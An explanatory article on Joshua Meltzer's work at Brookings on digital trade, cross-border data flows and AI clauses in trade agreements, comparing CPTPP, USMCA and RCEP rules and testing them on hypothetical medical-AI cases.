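# Joshua Meltzer and Brookings' work on AI, digital trade and data flows

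## Meltzer's role at Brookings and the trade rules behind the work

Joshua P. Meltzer is an Australian trade lawyer who led the work on digital trade at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Digital trade covers goods and services that people order or receive over the internet, and the data transfers this requires. His main proposals there were that governments should bind themselves by treaty to let data cross borders, that trade agreements should include commitments on artificial intelligence, and that international AI governance should run through many linked bodies instead of one central one. By March 2026 he had left for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.

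A private hospital might buy a diagnostic AI service from a company abroad. Software sends each chest scan to cloud servers in the company's home country, where a model marks possible tumors and returns the result to the radiologist. Every scan therefore involves a cross-border data flow, a transfer of data from one country to another. If the hospital's government passes a data localization law, which requires data to be stored or processed inside the country, the company must rent or build servers there or lose the customer. Whether the government is free to pass such a law depends partly on its promises to other governments in trade treaties, which were Meltzer's subject.

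### From negotiator to think tank

Meltzer earned degrees in law and commerce at Monash University in Melbourne, then a master's and a doctorate in law at the University of Michigan, according to *Dr Joshua Meltzer*, a Melbourne Law School staff profile. He worked as a trade lawyer and negotiator in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. He then worked at the Australian embassy in Washington, where he covered trade, climate and energy, according to the World Bank's *Joshua Meltzer*.

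Meltzer became a senior fellow in the Global Economy and Development program at Brookings. The Federalist Society's profile, *Joshua Meltzer*, lists him as leader of the Digital Economy and Trade Project. He also led Brookings' initiative on the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in July 2020. He co-led the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a track 1.5 dialogue, which is an unofficial meeting of government officials and outside experts.

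Meltzer addressed much of this work to people who make or judge policy. He testified before the US Congress, the US International Trade Commission and the European Parliament, and advised the World Bank on trade and privacy. He was an expert witness in the *Schrems II* litigation, in which the European Union's top court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. His November 2022 testimony to a Senate Finance subcommittee on e-commerce and digital services, *Prepared Testimony of Joshua P. Meltzer* (Meltzer, 2022), opened with a statement that the views were his own and not those of Brookings.

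Many online biographies still list Meltzer's former post at Brookings, including the Melbourne profile, which already gives his teaching for 2026. Anner, Appleton and colleagues note in a footnote to *USMCA Forward 2026*, Brookings' annual report on the agreement, that Meltzer edited the volume before moving to a new role at Amazon Web Services. His byline is on a Brookings tariff tracker dated December 2, 2025, and Brookings launched the report on March 4, 2026, so he probably moved between those dates. By April 2026 his name was missing from Brookings' *Experts*, the program's list of its scholars.

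His responsibilities went to more than one person. Christopher Sands, a specialist in US-Canada relations who also directs a center at Johns Hopkins University, now leads the USMCA initiative, according to Brookings' *Christopher Sands*. Sands shares the editing credit for the 2026 report with Meltzer and Brahima Coulibaly, who heads the program. In Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026 Launch* (2026), Sands said that it was his first appearance as lead scholar and that he had joined "not that long ago."

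Brookings lists Elham Tabassi as co-lead of FCAI, alongside Cameron Kerry of Brookings and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies. She holds the seat that Meltzer, a trade lawyer, used to hold. Tabassi also directs Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative, but she did not take over that job from Meltzer. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment in January 2025, with a start in March, when he was still there. An electrical engineer and standards specialist, she spent more than 25 years in US government service and was lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

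### Who paid, and what that shows

The move to Amazon raises a question about the earlier work, as do the funders listed in its best-known AI paper, *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer 2023). The paper uses "foundational AI model" to mean a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that others adapt to many uses. On the paper's acknowledgments page, Brookings thanks IBM and google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, for supporting the Global Economy and Development program. It also discloses that Meta, PwC, McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, all mentioned in the paper, are Brookings donors.

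Brookings discloses donations only in ranges. Google.org gave $2 million or more between July and December 2023, the half-year in which the paper came out, according to Brookings (2024). For the twelve months to June 2025, Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon.com at $500,000 to $999,999, Meta at $250,000 to $499,999 and Microsoft at $100,000 to $249,999. For the second half of 2025, the contributors list from Brookings (2026) puts both Amazon.com and Google.org at $500,000 to $999,999. These totals are for the whole institution and aren't broken down by scholar or project. *USMCA Forward 2026* names a different group of donors, made up of Canadian and Mexican business figures, a bank, food companies, a car-parts maker and a mining company. That list is openly incomplete, but it includes no cloud company.

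Brookings addresses concerns about donor influence with its general *Research independence and integrity policies*, which give scholars final authority over their methods, analysis and conclusions and bar staff from promoting any donor's interests. The acknowledgments page of the 2023 paper adds that the conclusions are the author's alone and do not reflect the funders' views. These are Brookings' statements about itself, and no outside audit has verified them.

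A company that sells cloud services generally does better if one data center can serve hospitals in ten countries than if each country demands its own. Local requirements can also help the largest cloud companies, however, because they can afford local data centers and their smaller rivals often cannot. Companies in that position gave money to Brookings, and one of them, Amazon, later employed Meltzer. This is not evidence that anyone influenced his conclusions. He was publishing at Brookings on the internet as a platform for trade by February 2014, more than a decade before he joined Amazon. The disclosure is most useful for deciding which parts of his work to read closely, above all those on how much room his proposed rules would leave governments to protect patients.

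### What the WTO already covers

The World Trade Organization (WTO), based in Geneva, has more than 160 members, which agree on common trade rules and bring complaints against members that break them. A complaint goes first to consultations and then to a panel. If the panel finds a breach and the losing government keeps the offending measure, the WTO can authorize the other side to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. This process has been impaired since December 2019, when the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. After that, a government that lost before a panel could stall the ruling by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body could not hear.

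The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) is the treaty that matters most for the hospital. It divides trade in services into four modes, according to who or what crosses the border. The hospital's purchase is mode 1, cross-border supply, because the company stays at home and only the service travels. A patient flying abroad for the scan would be mode 2. Mode 3 would be the company opening a diagnostic center in the hospital's country, and mode 4 would be its radiologist coming to work there for a time.

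Under GATS, each member writes a schedule of the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers, mode by mode, with any conditions it wants to keep. A government has few duties to let foreign suppliers into sectors it has not listed. The hospital's supplier would therefore look first for a mode 1 entry that covers its service.

Meltzer argues that a member with a mode 1 commitment in a sector has also committed to allow the data flows that deliver the service. He cites Appellate Body reports in two disputes, one over US measures against online gambling and the other over Chinese rules on publications and audiovisual products. The reasoning is sensible enough, since a promise to admit foreign diagnoses would be worth little if the government could stop the scans from leaving the country.

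GATS is still a narrow foundation. Governments drafted its rules before data flows had become a trade issue, and most wrote their schedules of commitments in the 1990s. A model that reads chest scans, for example, could be classed as a medical service or as data processing. A government may have opened only one of these to foreign suppliers, so a hospital's supplier could win or lose a case on the classification alone. The supplier's case would be even weaker if the hospital were public, because the main market-opening duties in GATS do not apply to what governments buy for their own use. Even a clear commitment is subject to an exception clause, which lets a government depart from it for stated reasons, such as privacy or security.

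The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade also leaves a gap, because it covers goods but not services. It obliges members to base their product regulations on international standards and to justify any departure. That duty could therefore apply to international AI standards, the voluntary technical documents on AI from bodies such as ISO/IEC. It can cover the rules for a scanner that the hospital buys with diagnostic software built in, but not the rules for the same software running on a foreign cloud. Meltzer points out that many AI systems will reach their users through the cloud, so the agreement misses a large part of the market where the duty is now needed.

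He did not expect the WTO to fill the gap. In his 2023 paper, he explained that this was because the WTO had difficulty dealing with new trade issues and because he thought geopolitical competition over AI would block progress in any forum that included all the rivals. He looked to smaller groups of governments instead.

### Smaller treaties, and how firmly they bind

A free trade agreement (FTA) is a treaty in which two or more countries lower trade barriers between them. WTO law normally requires a member to extend any trade advantage to all other members, but it exempts agreements that cover most of the trade between the partners. Recent FTAs have a digital trade chapter. USMCA has one, Chapter 19, and so does the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a pact that began among countries around the Pacific.

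These chapters go further than GATS because they deal with data directly. The hospital's supplier can cite one article on cross-border data flows and another against data localization, instead of deriving a right to send scans from an entry in a schedule. Such articles generally apply across the economy, apart from sectors and activities the treaty excludes, so it no longer matters much whether AI diagnosis counts as medicine or computing. Exception clauses apply here too, and a government that wants to keep patient records at home would rely on one.

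A digital economy agreement (DEA) is a treaty that covers only digital matters, often with softer promises to cooperate. Examples include the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, and an agreement between Australia and Singapore. Both address AI explicitly, unlike many FTAs. The parties to DEPA agreed to "endeavor" to promote ethical governance frameworks for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI, and to consider principles such as transparency and fairness.

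The word "endeavor" makes a large legal difference. Suppose first that the hospital's government has made a binding commitment not to require local storage, then passes a law that patient scans must stay in the country. Neither the supplier nor the hospital can sue under the trade agreement's ordinary procedure, so the supplier has to persuade its own government that the dispute is worth pursuing. The two governments consult, and if that fails, a panel compares the law with the agreement's text. The hospital's government will probably invoke the privacy exception. If the panel rejects that defense and the law stays in place, the complaining government may withdraw trade benefits of similar value.

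Suppose instead that the government has only promised to endeavor to promote frameworks for responsible AI, and then does nothing about AI in hospitals. A complaint would have to show that the government did not try, and a working group or a published strategy would probably be enough to rebut it. The promise still has some use, because it gives officials a reason to meet and compare rules, and a government unsure how to regulate medical AI can sign it without committing to particular rules. But the hospital's supplier could not safely base an investment on it.

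A treaty's title is a poor guide to how firmly it binds, because treaties mix strong and weak wording and readers have to check the verb in each article. The Australia-Singapore DEA commits the parties not to demand a program's source code (its human-readable instructions) as a condition of import, but its AI article is mostly about sharing research and working together. The CPTPP has firm rules on data, but its parties only "encourage" mechanisms for interoperability, which let data or products move between countries whose rules differ.

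Even the firmest treaty wording depends on governments being willing to use the dispute procedure and accept the result, and the contributors to *USMCA Forward 2026* disagree on this point. Barry Appleton, a trade lawyer at New York Law School, wrote a chapter on how to restore legal certainty when dispute settlement falters. At the launch, he described a shift toward "more leverage than law" and said that being right about the text now counts for less than reaching a deal. Maria L. Pagan's essay in the same volume is titled "The USMCA dispute settlement mechanism has been successful." Even if Pagan is right about the cases so far, Appleton's doubt matters to a supplier deciding where to put its servers, because the investment has to outlast the current politics in Washington.

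Treaties can also end, and USMCA allows a government to withdraw on six months' notice. It also requires a joint review after six years, when each government decides whether to extend the agreement for another sixteen years. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to extend it, a decision Sands and two other trade specialists discussed in Brookings' *USMCA fails to renew—but it's not over yet* (2026). Unless a government withdraws, the agreement and its digital chapter stay in force until 2036, and the three governments can still agree to extend it at a new review each year.

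## Rules for data flows and source code, and their exceptions

Meltzer was calling for binding rules on data when no major trade agreement yet applied them across the economy. In *Supporting the Internet as a Platform for International Trade*, Meltzer (2014) began with how businesses use data. Some transfers are trade in themselves, such as the online sale of a film or an accounting service. Others make trade possible, as when a manufacturer sends production data between its factories. He expected small companies and developing countries to gain most from open transfers. For example, IT services rose from 1 percent of US services imports from India in 1995 to 35 percent in 2012.

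Meltzer accepted restrictions on data flows that protect privacy, intellectual property or cybersecurity, but objected to protectionist ones that steer business to local companies, for example by blocking foreign sites. The trade rules of the time did little to distinguish the two. The US-Korea trade agreement had a firm rule on data for financial companies, but for everyone else the two governments only promised to "endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers. Meltzer thought this promise too weak and asked for binding commitments. eBay and FedEx, which both earn money from cross-border online shopping, supported his paper.

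### Why AI raised the stakes

In Brookings' *The impact of artificial intelligence on international trade* (December 2018), Meltzer applied the argument to AI. A machine-learning model needs many examples to learn from, including unusual ones. Speech recognition, for instance, needs recordings that capture local slang and intonation. Developers also depend on cloud computing, which relies on moving data between countries. A data localization law therefore shrinks the supply of training data and cuts developers off from the cloud services they use.

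Meltzer expected smaller countries to suffer most. The United States and China can train models on their own large populations, but a small country that wants good medical AI needs health data from elsewhere. This is true, though a small country's own localization law does not stop it from importing foreign data. The law does keep its patients' data out of foreign training sets, so foreign models may work less well on them.

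The argument now applies better to medicine than to chatbots. Developers of large language models take much of their text from the public web, which localization laws rarely cover, whereas medical scans are held by hospitals under strict legal control. But a developer can sometimes send the model to each hospital and train it there. This requires computing power at every site, so localization often makes training more expensive but not impossible.

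Meltzer also predicted in the 2018 paper that AI would expand trade, although he noted that automation and 3D printing could bring some production back home. His best evidence was a study of eBay, where machine translation raised exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 17.5 percent. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projected that AI could raise global trade by 34 to 37 percent by 2040, depending on the scenario. This supports his prediction that trade would grow, but it comes from simulations and does not show how much of the growth would depend on treaty rules for data.

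By November 2022 Meltzer was arguing from American self-interest. In testimony published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Opportunities and Challenges for Trade Policy in the Digital Economy* (2024), the record of a subcommittee hearing, he said the United States exported over three times as many digitally deliverable services as Germany and 2.2 times as many as the United Kingdom. He also cited a 2019 assessment by the US International Trade Commission, which found that USMCA's digital chapter was a key driver of the agreement's benefits to the US economy. Much of the gain in the commission's model came from lower uncertainty, because companies would invest more if they knew that governments could not easily put up new barriers later.

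### The four commitments

In a 2023 Brookings paper on foundational AI models, Meltzer combines four commitments that he thought would help AI. Governments would let data cross their borders, would not force companies to keep data in the country, would not demand source code as a condition of entering the market, and would have interoperable privacy laws.

The commitments on data flows and localization overlap, but a law can break one and not the other. If the hospital's government requires a copy of every scan to be kept on a local server but lets other copies go abroad, it mandates local storage without restricting transfers. If it bans transfers to one country, it restricts data flows without requiring the use of a local server.

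The source code commitment responds to a fear of forced technology transfer. If a supplier must hand over its code before it can sell a diagnostic system, a local rival may obtain it. Meltzer cited US government complaints that China made such demands, and argued that the demands slow the spread of AI because companies stay away.

Interoperability is the weakest of the four in practice. The International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023), the text of USMCA's Chapter 19, requires each government to have a legal framework that protects personal information. But governments only "should encourage" new mechanisms to make those frameworks compatible and "endeavor" to exchange information about them. The chapter recognizes one existing mechanism as valid, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific Rim economies. A company that joins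 writes a privacy policy to APEC's requirements, an approved reviewer checks it, and reviewers and privacy regulators enforce it.

### When privacy laws clash

In *International Data Flows and Privacy* (2018), Meltzer and the World Bank economist Aaditya Mattoo explained why a simple promise not to restrict data flows would not hold. When a company abroad handles a patient's data, the regulator in the patient's country is responsible for the patient's privacy but has no power over the company. The company's own regulator has that power but no duty to protect foreigners. Identical privacy laws would not close this gap, and a government that had promised free data flows would keep invoking the privacy exception.

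They proposed a bargain in which the country receiving the data would take on a legal duty to protect foreigners' privacy, and the country sending it would stop restricting transfers. They saw the beginnings of this in the CPTPP and the EU-US Privacy Shield. Under Privacy Shield, US companies promised to follow privacy principles close to EU law, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke the promise.

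In July 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in *Schrems II*, a case that grew out of the Austrian activist Max Schrems' complaint against Facebook. The court found that US surveillance law let intelligence agencies collect more data than was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent body that could order the agencies to stop. European companies could still use standard contractual clauses, which are model contracts approved by the EU, but they had to check whether the destination's laws would let the recipient honor the contract.

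The ruling exposed a weakness in the bargain. A trade treaty can require a government to pass a consumer privacy law, but such treaties normally exempt national security, which is where the European court found fault. Mattoo and Meltzer had already warned that Privacy Shield might not last, partly because it gave Europeans inadequate means of redress.

Since July 2023, transfers of personal data from the EU to US companies that sign up have relied on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which replaced Privacy Shield. Other companies mostly use standard contractual clauses. The framework depends on a 2022 executive order that limits US surveillance and creates a special court to hear Europeans' complaints, and a president can revoke that order. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and Philippe Latombe, the French politician who had challenged it, appealed.

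In *Privacy and/or Trade*, the law professors Chander and Schwartz found that more than sixty countries outside the EU now also judge whether other countries' privacy laws are good enough to allow personal data to be sent there. These countries do not all apply the same test. Chander and Schwartz expect current efforts to reconcile privacy and trade law to fail, which would benefit the largest companies because they can afford to deal with all these regimes.

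### Exceptions in three treaties

How much freedom a government keeps depends mostly on the exception clauses. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Selected provisions* (2023) sets CPTPP's article on data transfers beside its counterpart in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a pact among China, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the countries of Southeast Asia. The two articles look similar apart from their exceptions.

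CPTPP lets a government restrict transfers to achieve any "legitimate public policy objective." The restriction must not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and it must not be greater than the objective requires. CPTPP's localization ban has the same exception. RCEP lets a government take any measure that "it considers necessary" for such an objective, and a footnote confirms that the government itself decides what is necessary.

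USMCA is the strictest of the three. Its data transfer article resembles CPTPP's, but a footnote rules out any measure that treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. Its localization article is a single sentence with no exceptions.

In his Senate testimony, Meltzer blurred this difference by describing the commitments on both data flows and localization as subject to exceptions in the style of GATS Article XIV, the WTO's list of permitted reasons for restricting trade in services. He cited both USMCA articles. At the same hearing, Patrick Woodall, research director of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the largest US labor federation, called the localization ban absolute.

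Meltzer was right about USMCA as a whole, although Woodall was right about the article. USMCA's exceptions chapter incorporates part of the GATS list, including exceptions for measures necessary to protect health or enforce privacy laws. A government can therefore defend a localization law, but only for one of the incorporated reasons. Under CPTPP, it can cite any legitimate objective. Mattoo and Meltzer had observed that CPTPP's wording addressed a concern that the GATS list was too short.

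| | CPTPP | USMCA | RCEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting data transfers | Allowed for any legitimate objective, if no stricter than required | Similar, but the measure must be "necessary" and a footnote narrows the exception | Allowed if the government considers it necessary |
| Requiring local servers | Same exception as for transfers | No exception in the article; only the treaty's general exceptions | Same exception as for transfers |
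| Demanding source code | Banned for mass-market software, except in critical infrastructure | Banned for all software and for algorithms, except in specific investigations or proceedings | No ban |
| Disputes | Panel can rule | Panel can rule | Consultations only |

### Testing a health data law

Suppose the government of the hospital's country lets scans go abroad for diagnosis but requires companies to use servers inside the country whenever they train AI on patient data. The foreign supplier wants to improve its model with the scans it already receives, and the supplier's government brings a complaint under the CPTPP.

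The first issue is whether the treaty covers the data. CPTPP's e-commerce chapter, as reproduced on China's Belt and Road Portal, excludes information that a government holds or that someone processes on its behalf. It would therefore cover a private hospital's records but probably not a public hospital's. The government may also have negotiated a reservation for its health sector, but it cannot add one later on its own, according to an analysis on the website of Public Citizen, a US consumer group.

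If the chapter applies, the law breaks both the data transfer and the localization commitments, so the case depends on the exception. Patient privacy is clearly a legitimate objective. The complaining government would point out that the same scans already leave the country for diagnosis, and ask why training is more dangerous. If ministers had promoted the law as a way to build a national AI industry, that would suggest disguised protectionism.

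The complaining government would also propose less restrictive measures, such as removing names from the scans or binding the supplier by contract. Under WTO case law, which a CPTPP panel would probably consult, an alternative counts only if it gives the level of protection the defending government has chosen. That government could reply, as *Schrems II* suggests, that a contract does not bind foreign intelligence agencies. A law limited to identifiable records, with permits for transfers to countries with strong safeguards, would have a good chance of surviving, but a blanket ban that also covered properly anonymized scans would probably fail.

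Under RCEP, the law would break the same two commitments, but the defending government would decide for itself whether the law was necessary. The complaining government could still argue that it was disguised protectionism, but no panel would hear the argument, because RCEP excludes its e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement. The two governments would consult, and if that failed, they could take the matter to a joint committee of the members. If the defending government called the law an essential security measure, the others could not dispute it.

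### Source code and the critics

Woodall objected to more than the wording of exceptions. He argued that rich countries had built up protections for workers and consumers before earlier trade rules arrived, but that digital trade rules came before governments had worked out how to regulate the technology. Broad bans on regulation could then keep it unregulated. He thought governments should decide these matters at home and trade law should leave them room to do so.

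Woodall doubted that exceptions would help, because governments had successfully defended fewer than 5 percent of the measures challenged as trade barriers at the WTO. That figure, from Public Citizen, is a poor guide to how most regulations would fare, because governments tend to challenge the measures they expect to beat. Still, given this record, a government cannot count on an exception once a case reaches a panel. He also noted that US trade officials had listed privacy measures in the EU, Canada, India and elsewhere as possible trade barriers.

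On source code, he was concerned with software that hires, monitors and fires people. An agency that suspects a hiring program of rejecting older applicants may need to see how it works, and a ban on demanding the code could make that harder.

USMCA partly addresses this. According to the International Trade Administration text, a regulator or court can require a company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding. The regulator or court must protect the code from unauthorized disclosure. The agency investigating the hiring program could therefore get the code.

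The carve-out does not mention independent auditors, academic researchers or trade unions. A law that made companies open their code to these groups before selling a product would probably break the commitment. It is also unclear whether a regulator could demand the code of every diagnostic system before approval, since that might not count as a "specific" examination.

CPTPP has no equivalent exception for regulators. Its source code article (excerpted in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*) lets a government require changes to code to make it comply with the law, though it does not expressly let a regulator read the code. But the article covers only mass-market software, so it would not apply to a system built for a single hospital.

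AI auditors often need other information more than source code. A model's behavior depends largely on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and neither is source code in the ordinary sense. A health regulator can also learn a lot by making the supplier run the system on test scans and report its errors by age and sex, which the source code articles do not forbid. The critics' case is therefore strongest where an audit requires the code and the auditor is not a public authority.

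### The American retreat

In October 2023, the US government moved toward the critics' position by withdrawing its support for rules on data flows, localization and source code in the WTO's e-commerce talks. It said Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. Woodall had made much the same argument at a hearing a year earlier, quoting US Trade Representative Katherine Tai, who wanted digital trade policy "grounded in how it affects our people and our workers." Meltzer had urged the opposite at the same hearing. He warned that China was leading the development of digital rules in RCEP and had applied to join CPTPP, where it could influence future rules.

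The WTO talks continued without those rules. A note accompanying the chair's draft, the WTO's *Electronic Commerce Agreement* (2024), described it as a "commercially meaningful and inclusive package." The version that negotiators settled in July 2024 includes provisions on electronic signatures and customs duties on electronic transmissions, but no general commitments on data flows, localization or source code. The United States still did not endorse it. Adding the agreement to WTO law requires the consent of every member, and India objected.

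Countries that want stronger rules must therefore look to smaller groups, as Meltzer had expected. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025) recommended that CPTPP members adopt the WTO text as a baseline, add stronger commitments of their own, and widen the agreement's e-commerce chapter to cover cloud computing, data sharing and AI governance.

Chapter 19 of USMCA is still binding, even though the US refused in July 2026 to extend the agreement. Later that month, *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) listed the rules on data flows, localization and source code among the chapter's most important commitments. Its publisher, ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wants the three governments to strengthen the chapter. But companies must now plan around yearly reviews, so they have less of the certainty that accounted for much of the benefit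 the trade commission estimated in 2019.

It is unclear what the governments want from the chapter. ICPA, a trade compliance association, found no comprehensive US or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government documents, according to its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*. US technology companies have complained about Canada's online streaming and news laws and Mexico's cloud rules for financial companies. Canada has suggested a "sovereign cloud" for government data, which could fall outside Chapter 19 because the chapter does not apply to government procurement. ITIF considers that exemption one of the chapter's flaws. ICPA also lists a possible side letter on AI, which could cover model weights as well as source code.

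## Using trade agreements to govern AI

Rules on data flows and source code make it easier to sell an AI system abroad, but they do not require the system to be safe or fair. In his November 2023 paper on foundational AI models, Meltzer proposed that trade agreements also help governments regulate AI. He expected countries to do most of the regulating themselves. But one country's rules can raise costs for developers and users elsewhere, and regulators can learn from each other, so he wanted trade agreements to bring national rules closer together.

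### The first AI clauses

Meltzer started from three agreements. He thought the free trade agreement between New Zealand and the United Kingdom went furthest. The two governments agreed to take account of international principles when they develop AI rules, to regulate according to risk, and to acknowledge industry-led standards. They also agreed to cooperate on enforcement, research and algorithmic transparency. The text published by the UK government lists AI as one of several "emerging technologies," alongside quantum and sensing technologies.

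DEPA's parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks," as reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Artificial Intelligence Clause in Contracts*. Companies may be free to ignore a framework even if a government promotes it.

In their DEA, Australia and Singapore agreed to take part in writing international AI standards, as well as to cooperate on research. They also agreed to "endeavor to exchange information" about conformity assessment, the testing and certification that show whether a product meets the rules.

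By February 2025, nine trade agreements had a dedicated AI provision, according to Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025). Six did not name the framework that governments should follow, so two parties could comply with the same clause while following different principles. The other three, all with the UK, referred to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, or to the Global Partnership on AI, which has since merged with the OECD's AI work.

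### From forum to treaty

Meltzer wanted to strengthen these clauses by dividing the work among several institutions. Forums such as the G7 would develop principles and try new forms of cooperation, while standards bodies would write the technical detail. Governments would then write the results they trusted into trade agreements as commitments, and regulators would bring their experience back to the forums.

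In July 2023, large technology companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to publish their safety procedures. The G7 built on these commitments in its Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI, which it released on October 30. Meltzer proposed that trade agreements refer to the code and make its disclosure provisions binding.

A treaty would outlast a change of government and could give other countries a way to complain. But trade treaties bind governments, not companies, so each government would still have to pass a law or write the code into its purchasing contracts. Treaties are also slow to amend. In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (2025), the lawyers Kushe and Mugdha suggest putting AI definitions in an annex that a joint committee of the parties can update.

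### Borrowing from product and food rules

Meltzer's most ambitious proposals adapt two WTO agreements. The first is the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). Article 2.4 requires governments to follow international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. In 2002, Peru used this duty to win a dispute over an EU rule that let companies sell only one species of fish as "sardines," although an international food standard allowed others. Peru had to prove that the standard would have served the EU's aims, so the duty is somewhat less strict than in Meltzer's summary, where the regulating government must justify departing from a standard.

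He proposed extending the duty from goods to AI services. Governments could adapt a standard to local conditions, and a regulation that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the treaty. Regulators would also have to take public comments and give reasons for their decisions, which would make it harder to pass off protectionism as a local need.

Meltzer recognized that the exception could remove much of this duty. The EU's AI Act requires companies to manage risks to people's fundamental rights, while ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management, covers how an organization manages its own risks. European standards bodies could reasonably conclude that the standard does not meet the law's requirements and write their own. The EU is one of the most important AI regulators, so a duty it could avoid in this way would leave a large gap.

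The second model is the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. Article 5.1 requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment. They can choose how much risk to accept, but cannot restrict trade more than they need to reach that level of protection. Meltzer gets two citations wrong, though neither error affects his argument. His footnote cites Article 5.5 for the limit on trade restrictions, which is in Article 5.6, and he cites TBT Article 5 for mutual recognition, which is in Article 6.

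An AI version would name the risks that governments must assess and require them to explain any practice stricter than necessary for their chosen level of protection. New Zealand and the UK promised "risk-based" regulation without specifying how to assess the risk, and these requirements would make that promise somewhat more specific.

The comparison with food is weakest for general-purpose models. A food scientist can often estimate how much of a substance is harmful, but, as Meltzer himself pointed out, the developer of a foundational model may not know how other companies will use it. Evidence of harm may come only after a product is in wide use. The EU lost a WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. It kept the ban, and the United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs.

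A government that restricted an AI system as a precaution could face a similar complaint. The SPS agreement allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as the government seeks more and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Meltzer's outline has no such provision, and an AI treaty would need one.

### Testing, purchasing and computing power

Under a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country can test a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the result. Meltzer wanted such agreements for AI products and for audits of foundational models. Governments would have to agree on who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit report must contain. This work is useful but slow. The medical device part of the mutual recognition agreement that the United States and the EU signed in 1998, for example,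 never became fully operational.

He also wanted governments to base their AI purchasing contracts on international standards and to treat foreign and domestic bidders equally. GATS does very little for a company selling to public hospitals, and this proposal would help such a company more than his others would.

Other proposals would have treaties refer to existing documents. Meltzer suggested the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as an agreed tool for assessing risk, partly because it already refers to many international standards. But other governments do not control the framework, so a treaty would have to specify which version applies. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, one of the risks that Meltzer wanted cooperation to address.

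He also suggested that trade agreements refer to the OECD's 2022 declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. This would at least bring in the issue that ended Privacy Shield. The reference would record a shared understanding, but would not by itself let a European patient stop an American intelligence agency from reading their scan.

Meltzer's last main proposal was to lower barriers to the chips, cloud services and data that developers need. His examples were Turkey's ban on cloud computing in public institutions and South Korea's security requirements for cloud providers, both of which are restrictions by importing countries. The United States, an exporter, has imposed some of the tightest limits on access to advanced chips by restricting sales to China. Meltzer described those controls but proposed no trade commitment to limit them. Kushe and Mugdha would require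 a government to notify its treaty partners before restricting exports of AI chips, except in urgent national security cases.

### A triage tool sold in two forms

Suppose a company exports software that reads chest scans and moves the urgent ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. The importing country requires a national laboratory to test the software's accuracy and a radiologist to confirm every ranking.

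The company first sells the tool inside a scanner. The scanner is a product, so the TBT agreement applies. The government must base its test on any relevant international standard, unless the standard is unsuitable, and must not restrict trade more than necessary. It must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, but only if it is satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as its own. If the health ministry has good reason to doubt the foreign laboratory, it can require a second test.

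The TBT agreement no longer applies if the company then moves the same software to servers abroad and hospitals upload their scans. If the government has made a GATS commitment for this service, it faces a weaker rule on technical standards, under which a panel takes account of international standards that the government applies. If it has made no commitment, that rule does not help the company. A digital trade chapter may protect the transfer of scans and the source code, but it does not stop the national laboratory from repeating a reliable foreign test.

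Under Meltzer's proposals, the government would have to start from international standards in both cases. With a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in the exporting country could test the tool once against the importing country's rules. The government could still add scans from local patients to the test, because the duty to start from international standards would allow for local conditions.

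The health ministry would also have to produce a risk assessment for the rule that a radiologist must confirm every ranking. The rule would probably survive, since a patient whose urgent scan waits too long may die, and the government can choose to accept very little risk. A ban on the online version alone would be harder to defend, because the ministry would need evidence of a risk that the scanner did not pose, such as hospitals losing their connection to the server.

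### What the proposals leave out

Meltzer excluded AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue human goals), superhuman AI and national security. He said other forums were discussing these issues and that trade agreements might not be well suited to them. That limit is reasonable for a paper but would be hard to maintain in a treaty, which could constrain laws against the dangers it was meant to leave out. For example, a law requiring safety tests before the release of a powerful model would also affect trade in AI services. The treaty's duties to follow international standards and assess risk would therefore apply to that law unless the treaty excluded it or the government could rely on a security exception.

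The proposals also depend on standards being ready in time. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which can take years. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, partly because the supporting standards were late.

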